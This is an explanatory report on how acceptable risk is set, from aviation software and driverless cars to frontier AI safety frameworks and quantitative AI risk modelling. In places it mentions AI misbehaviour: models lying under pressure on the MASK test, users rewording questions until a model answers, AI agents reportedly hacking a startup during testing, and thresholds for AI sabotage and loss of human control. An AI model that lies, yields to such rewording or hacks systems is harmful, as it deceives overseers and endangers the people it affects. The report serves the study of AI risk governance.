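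The factor is a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Arup found factors of 3 on some British railways, 3 to 8 on a Canadian one and 1 to 100 at an energy company. Ireland's main railway company instead adjusts the value it places on preventing a death, tripling it for accidents where the railway has the main duty of care and halving it for accidents where the victim was acting illegally.

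Companies don't always compare the costs of a safety measure with its benefits, even when a lot of money is at stake. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, reported £262 million of costs associated with a programme to protect track workers from trains. Arup found that Network Rail had never made this comparison for the programme. Managers believed they had to do the work once they had agreed it with the regulator, but the regulator thought the test of reasonable practicability still applied.

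### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, copy the limits used in other industries, or weigh costs against benefits.

British regulators have looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people who live near a reactor may have had no say in the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. US nuclear regulators chose a closer comparison, coal, because it was the main alternative for generating the same electricity.

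Koessler and colleagues think that most regulators have reviewed and copied limits from elsewhere, which may explain why a one-in-a-million limit on individual risk is so common. Copying makes regulation more consistent, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because the regulators who copied it didn't work it out independently.

Few regulators have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for a given risk of death. They measured the benefit by company revenue, then applied the same ratio of risk to revenue in shipping. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit for activities that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them, such as basic scientific research.

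Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit came partly from the accident record and partly from a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight-hours.

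### Why tests alone cannot certify aircraft software

Engineers can make a mechanical system extremely reliable by fitting a spare. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This doesn't work for two copies of the same program, because software fails from mistakes in writing or specifying it rather than from wear, and both copies contain the same mistakes.

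In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether tests could show that software meets aviation's limit. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

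They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and having a computer take a majority vote on their outputs. If the versions failed independently, the vote would be far more reliable than any single version. But experiments had shown that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Confirming that the versions were independent enough would take about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

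Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how confident a test should make someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate. If that person treats every possible rate as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

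After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For a 99% chance, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without failing. A short test can justify great confidence only if there was already good reason to expect the program to be reliable.

Knowing how engineers designed and built a program can give some reason to trust it. Aviation regulators rely on this knowledge rather than asking manufacturers to measure a failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the manufacturer first classifies a program by the worst consequence its failure could have. For the most critical class, it must trace the code back to written requirements, show that its tests exercise each condition in every decision, and have people other than the developers check much of the work. These steps make dangerous mistakes less likely,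 but nobody can use them to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

The approach also depends on judging the consequences correctly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had not classified that malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the error, because the specification itself and the assumption about pilots were wrong.

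### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems already released to the public under these kinds of rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and federal law describes vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. The federal regulator doesn't approve a driving system before release, but it can require a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits.

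Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The company would presumably change the software many times in those years, and each change would make the earlier miles weaker evidence of the current system's safety.

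When Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, its cars had recently driven about 65,000 miles there with nobody behind the wheel, and about 6 million more with a trained person ready to take over. This driving record was not enough on its own to justify the release, so Waymo also had to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, tests on closed tracks and analysis of what could go wrong.

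Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo set out criteria for releasing new software in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The criteria include hazard analysis, cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests and the predicted risk of collisions, and the company's own managers decide whether a new version meets them. As with aircraft software, no single test result determines whether a version is released.

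European rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, include a suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Showing that vehicles meet this limit by driving alone would take about 900 million miles without a death, so the rules also require scenario tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. In January 2026, a United Nations working party endorsed a draft global regulation that takes a similar approach. It calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

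The evidence after release has been encouraging. Waymo's published data up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 80% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company made these comparisons itself, and they depend on adjusting human crash rates for where the cars drive and for unreported crashes. Still, the differences are large enough that modest errors in the adjustments wouldn't reverse them.

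The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths on average in 127 million miles, and would have a one in four chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would therefore not have shown that the cars were less likely than human drivers to kill people. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence much sooner.

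A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so the fault barely affected the crash statistics, but it put children at risk, and any competent driver knows not to do it.

Comparing a self-driving car with a human driver also requires choosing a standard of human driving. The standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" drivers. This is more demanding than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles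 an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal regulator opened an investigation, which included whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

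## The thresholds AI developers and regulators use

No regulator has set a standard for general-purpose AI models comparable to the "careful and competent" driver standard in British law. Developers decide in their own policies how dangerous a model must be before they add safeguards or hold it back.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would each adopt one. Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose those thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or release the model.

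The companies did not agree on what counted as intolerable, and each could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people would use the model. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), published shortly before the deadline, presented its framework as keeping the Seoul promise. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and nearly all based their thresholds on capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the elements the twelve share.

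The table compares four of those companies with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not sign in Seoul but adopted its own policy in December 2026.

| Developer | What it measures | What crossing the line triggers | What remains a judgement | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards |
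| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, scope for sabotage by the model, and the pace of AI research | Planned safeguards and published risk analysis | Whether the benefits justify the risk | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals all have strong safety measures |
| Google DeepMind | Ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A safety case, which a company body must accept before release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Rivals' safeguards are one factor in the decision |
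| xAI | How often the system answers forbidden questions, and how often it lies in a test | No release until the rates fall below fixed limits | Which questions to forbid and test | The limits stay the same |
| DeepSeek | Ability compared with the best open-weight and closed models | Extra review, or proof of a safety margin, before release of the weights | Where the red lines are and how large the margin must be | Rivals' progress moves the levels |

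### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it last fully revised in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

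A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The first version of the framework, in 2023, was stricter as written, because it allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower.

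The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI also planned to build in safeguards earlier and to monitor models more closely throughout development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten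 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, told reporters that staff could not proceed with training runs until the runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes".

OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release. The company contains models in isolated environments during research. It tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour before and during internal use, and adds protection against misuse on public release. This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, because the breach happened during testing, and safeguards triggered only before release would have come too late.

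### Anthropic's separation of plans from recommendations

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. The latest version, as of July, is 3.4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be worse off. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot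 commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for the more dangerous abilities. One threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more of the ways people might use such a model, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting the threat early. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, which it does not promise to meet itself. Under that standard, developers would make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably bypass a model's safeguards or cause a catastrophe by stealing it.

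The policy's three other thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI classed Astra as Critical.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must estimate the risk each threat still poses after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to how the FDA assesses a drug than a capability threshold is, except that the company judges its own product. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report.

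Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can already make such arguments, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, the situation that prompted the rewrite. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

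Critics of the new policy include Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who complained that it abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays the complaint and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, who pointed to costly steps such as delaying the Mythos model. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would break, and it welcomes the Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

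### A threshold that is hard to recognise

Applying a capability threshold can involve a lot of judgement, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is probably the cause.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if a single year brings that much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate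 further if the trend continues.

Nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its threshold for AI research had been met, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It has since clarified the threshold's definition twice. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress steady.

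In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 published the day before, Anthropic had said the model itself probably did not meet the threshold.

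The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. There is good reason to allow this, since benchmarks can reveal a faster trend only after researchers have built the models that produced it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic has largely kept it confidential, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant.

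Crossing the threshold does not bar Anthropic from releasing anything. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. In an earlier filing that month, it also said it was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

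### Google DeepMind's safety cases and xAI's percentages

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs tests designed to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and the company releases the model only if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Some large-scale internal uses also require a safety case.

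The wording of these levels is somewhat closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's. The first level for cyberattacks, for instance, refers to enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for a severe scale and no method for calculating expected harm. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unsigned summary, adds that the company may consider its security acceptable if it is at least as good as its peers'. This would make the standard depend on how careful those peers are.

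xAI, the developer of Grok, has set numerical limits. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. To reduce the risk of losing control of a model, xAI also required a rate of lying below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes.

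These limits are unusually easy to check, but they apply to how a system behaves in a test and not to the harm it could do. If a system had a 5% chance of answering each time someone asked a forbidden question, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice, attempts aren't independent. A system might always refuse one question and always answer another. But a determined user can keep rewording a question until the system answers, so a low average rate of answers may give little protection against the users who pose the most risk. The limit on lying is also very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

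### DeepSeek's moving levels

DeepSeek became popular largely by publishing its models' weights. On 3 December 2026 it set out conditions for withholding them. It considers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each risk, it compares a new model with what rivals have already released (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

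Inc. Russia describes three levels of DeepSeek model, each with its own release requirements. An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight models in a given area, and DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks. An L2 model equals or beats those models but trails the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may also publish it in stages. An L3 model matches or beats the best closed systems in at least one dangerous area, and DeepSeek must show a sufficient safety margin before publishing its weights. If DeepSeek cannot, it may delay the release, offer a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities.

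DeepSeek assesses access through its website separately from the release of a model's weights, so it could offer a model online while withholding the weights. It also plans to test models intended for download with its online service's protections switched off, since those protections don't come with the weights.

The levels depend on rival models, so a model's level can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is as good at hacking as the best closed systems. The model is L3, so DeepSeek has to show a safety margin. If DeepSeek waits a year and other companies publish models that are better at hacking, the same model is L1 and needs only the standard checks. Its marginal risk would probably be lower by then, but the models used for comparison may have been too dangerous to publish.

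The safety margin at L3 is meant to provide a firmer limit, but it depends on red lines that DeepSeek sets itself. The company says it bases them mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The same article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's policy is therefore an advance on common practice, even though it leaves so much to judgement.

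### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has specified in more detail than most governments how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

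Under Measure 4.1, a company must describe in advance how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, though the company may add estimates of risk or evidence of the model's inclinations. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company must also justify why using the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case, almost the same four that DeepSeek chose.

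For example, a company might define three tiers of cyberattack ability. A model in the first can explain known flaws in software, one in the second can write working attacks on ordinary office networks, and one in the third can break into well-defended systems by itself. The company decides its current safeguards are adequate for the second tier but not the third. It then tests a new model, which breaks into none of the well-defended systems but gets most of the way into several.

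The result is below the third tier, but the Code also requires a safety margin in case the testers failed to get the model's best performance, the model improves after the tests, or users get around the safeguards. With a reasonable margin, the company would probably have to treat this model as if it had reached the third tier.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no minimum. Anthropic's experience suggests that a number would be hard to defend. Its 2023 policy called for a 6-fold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous. Anthropic later admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer. In 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

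Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding.

The Code therefore requires companies to choose their criteria before releasing a model, but it does not set the acceptable level of risk. Two companies could test identical models, place the risk tiers differently, and reach opposite decisions while both following the procedure. The EU's AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but neither it nor the Code sets a figure comparable to aviation's one in a billion.

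California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also leaves the choice to companies. Under the law, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify models capable of such harm. The law doesn't specify how likely the harm must be before a company has to hold a model back.

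### How the policies score, and what they leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most detailed independent grading, scores all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible.

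Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of what the researchers wanted was missing from every framework. Almost no company had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified which AI abilities would lead it to pause development, or described a systematic search for risks it had not thought of. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had published ratings in July 2025 that gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

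These scores measure how closely a document resembles good practice in older industries. A company could write an excellent framework and then ignore it. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which would probably gain marks for its overall risk assessments and lose some for weaker commitments to pause.

Developers can reasonably use capability levels as thresholds, since a model's abilities are much easier to evaluate than its risk. These levels also give engineers time to prepare, because engineers can often anticipate an ability before a model has it. Anthropic found that a fixed list of safeguards for future levels was too rigid, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about a model's risk.

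This approach can leave the likelihood of harm out of the decision. A company might offer one model to 200 vetted biologists and publish the weights of an equally capable one for anyone to download. Both models would cross the same capability threshold, although the second is far more likely to reach someone who wants to start an epidemic. Companies do consider who will have access when they choose safeguards, but without a stated limit on risk, they have no standard for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

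Separate thresholds can also hide a model's total risk. Anthropic's policy and the EU Code both call for a judgement of overall risk but, like the standard for medical devices, neither provides a way to add the risks up.

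## Whether acceptable AI risk can be given a number

A company that relies on capability thresholds needs a reason for where it sets them. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving them from a limit on harm. US nuclear regulators similarly use their general safety goals to decide which new requirements power plants must meet.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

The company, or preferably a regulator, starts by setting the highest acceptable probability of a given harm and defining which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, which fits how companies plan, though a biological weapon may take several years to develop and so fall outside that period. The limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models worldwide. It might include only harms that would not have happened without the model and that follow directly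 from its development or use. Such a limit would cover an attack carried out with the model's help, but not the hardship of workers who lost their jobs to AI.

The company then draws up a risk model, a map of the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to the harm. For a biological attack, somebody has to want to carry one out, get useful help from the system, obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and release it. Nobody can map every route to a disaster, so Koessler and her co-authors suggest starting with a few important ones. The company uses the map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It can draw on near misses, small incidents and trends in AI abilities, and check how much its estimate changes when the inputs change.

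The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects 100 serious attempts a year and believes that 1% of them would get help from the model despite its safeguards. On average, the model would then assist one attempt a year, so it may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to that attempt's chance of success. A model that could add more than this is over the capability threshold.

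The company could not directly test for an effect this small. Even if nobody ever succeeded without the model, researchers would have to watch about 300,000 people try and fail with its help to show, by the rule of three, that the model added less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. So although the limit on harm is exact, the company has to use a test it can run, such as a set of questions about laboratory work, and rely on experts' educated guesses about what score corresponds to that much help.

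Now suppose that the company has built the model, and experts estimate that it would add 0.1% to each assisted attempt's chance of success. The added risk is about

100 × 1% × 0.1% = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit.

Each of the three figures might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the right decision depends on where the true risk lies in the resulting range. If all three are ten times too high, the true risk is 1 in a million, and the model is well within the limit. If all three are ten times too low, there would be 100 assisted attempts a year, each with an added 1% chance of success. The company should then expect one successful attack a year on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one in any year.

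The extremes are less likely than the middle, because all three errors would have to be in the same direction. Suppose each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 3% chance of being within the limit. If one mistake affects all three figures equally, such as generally overestimating how capable terrorists are, the chance is about 14%. Either way, the estimate is good enough to justify holding this model back.

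Justifying a release is harder. Suppose better safeguards cut the share of attempts that get help to 1 in 100,000. The best estimate of the risk is then 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit. Under the same assumptions about error, the chance that the true risk is above the limit is still 17% to 29%.

### Leaving room for error

The company in the example has to decide whether a best estimate below the limit is enough. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, offer two possible tests for measurements of how much a model helps people. Developers could check that either the average or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. Checking the upper end is stricter and resembles the FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the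 researchers recommend a larger study to narrow the interval. A larger study can measure more precisely how much a model helps volunteers, but it would not show how many terrorists there are.

Raman and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin of safety. They would act once the increase in risk is "substantial", meaning more than barely detectable, and before it becomes severe. For models whose weights a company intends to publish, they suggest a capability threshold of perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because when they wrote in early 2025, users could easily bypass or remove nearly all of them. In the invented example, that would mean assuming all 100 attempts get help, which raises the original estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

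Besides sudden disasters, the Berkeley recommendations by Raman and her colleagues cover discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption, which may do severe harm as many small effects add up. A limit on the yearly chance of one terrible event doesn't fit these harms well. For them, the researchers favour combining risk estimates with evidence about how models behave and where people use them. They want regulators to set the acceptable severity of harm with advice from many kinds of people, and they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because reliable data may not arrive until the harm has occurred.

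### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

Estimating whether a model meets a risk limit is harder than writing the limit down, and most of the arguments over risk thresholds are about what to do when the estimates are poor.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating a limit anyway. A risk limit concerns harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. A limit also allows comparisons between dangers. If a company measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most. Capability thresholds for the two might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A limit also makes a worrying estimate harder to ignore. And it leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe measures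 that may soon be out of date.

But there have been few incidents from which to estimate the risk, and experts can easily overlook a route to disaster. A limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates. In the invented example, a company that lowered each of the three figures by a factor of five would get 1 in 125,000 and pass. Each change would be well within the estimate's margin of error, so an outsider would struggle to show that any of them was dishonest. Koessler and her co-authors suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, involving people from outside the company, and having regulators check the results.

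They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically be barred from releasing the model. The company might also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but it lets a company that wants to release a model easily dismiss an inconvenient estimate.

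In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticize companies that give no numbers for AI risk. All three think that AI far beyond human ability would most likely lead to disaster. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none included a process for estimating probabilities. They argue that a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide range, and should include the chance that it has overlooked a danger or failed to detect one. They suspect that companies avoid publishing such estimates because honest ones would make the companies look reckless.

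Anthropic's policy now requires estimates of residual risk, but companies still say little about how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on stating its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

Collman and his co-authors are right that leaving out a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has estimated how much. A published estimate also shows people where they disagree. Someone who rejects the 1 in 1,000 in the invented example has to say whether they expect fewer attempts, better safeguards or less useful help. But a number can make a value judgement look like a technical finding. Participants raised this danger at a discussion during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the OECD's summary.

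### What happened when researchers tried

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from SaferAI and other organisations, models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss.

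One scenario concerns criminal gangs that use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized businesses. With little or no use of AI, Murray and colleagues estimated that ten such gangs would each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% would succeed, and that each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. The yearly loss is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

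The researchers then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change these figures, and nine agreed. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how much an AI system able to do each one would help the gangs. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers online and made a second round of estimates.

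This takes weeks or months for one scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five imaginary experts. They also had it estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its answers with the real experts'. A computer combined the estimates by drawing random values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times.

With the best AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of results. The upper figure is about 200 times the lower one. For an AI system able to do all the tasks, the estimates ranged from $30 million to $2.9 billion a year. The second range is probably the better guide to the most capable models of 2026, which are much better at hacking.

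Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They matched the human experts closely on probabilities, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total losses far more, in some cases by over ten times as much. They also made some odd mistakes. One gave a figure a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

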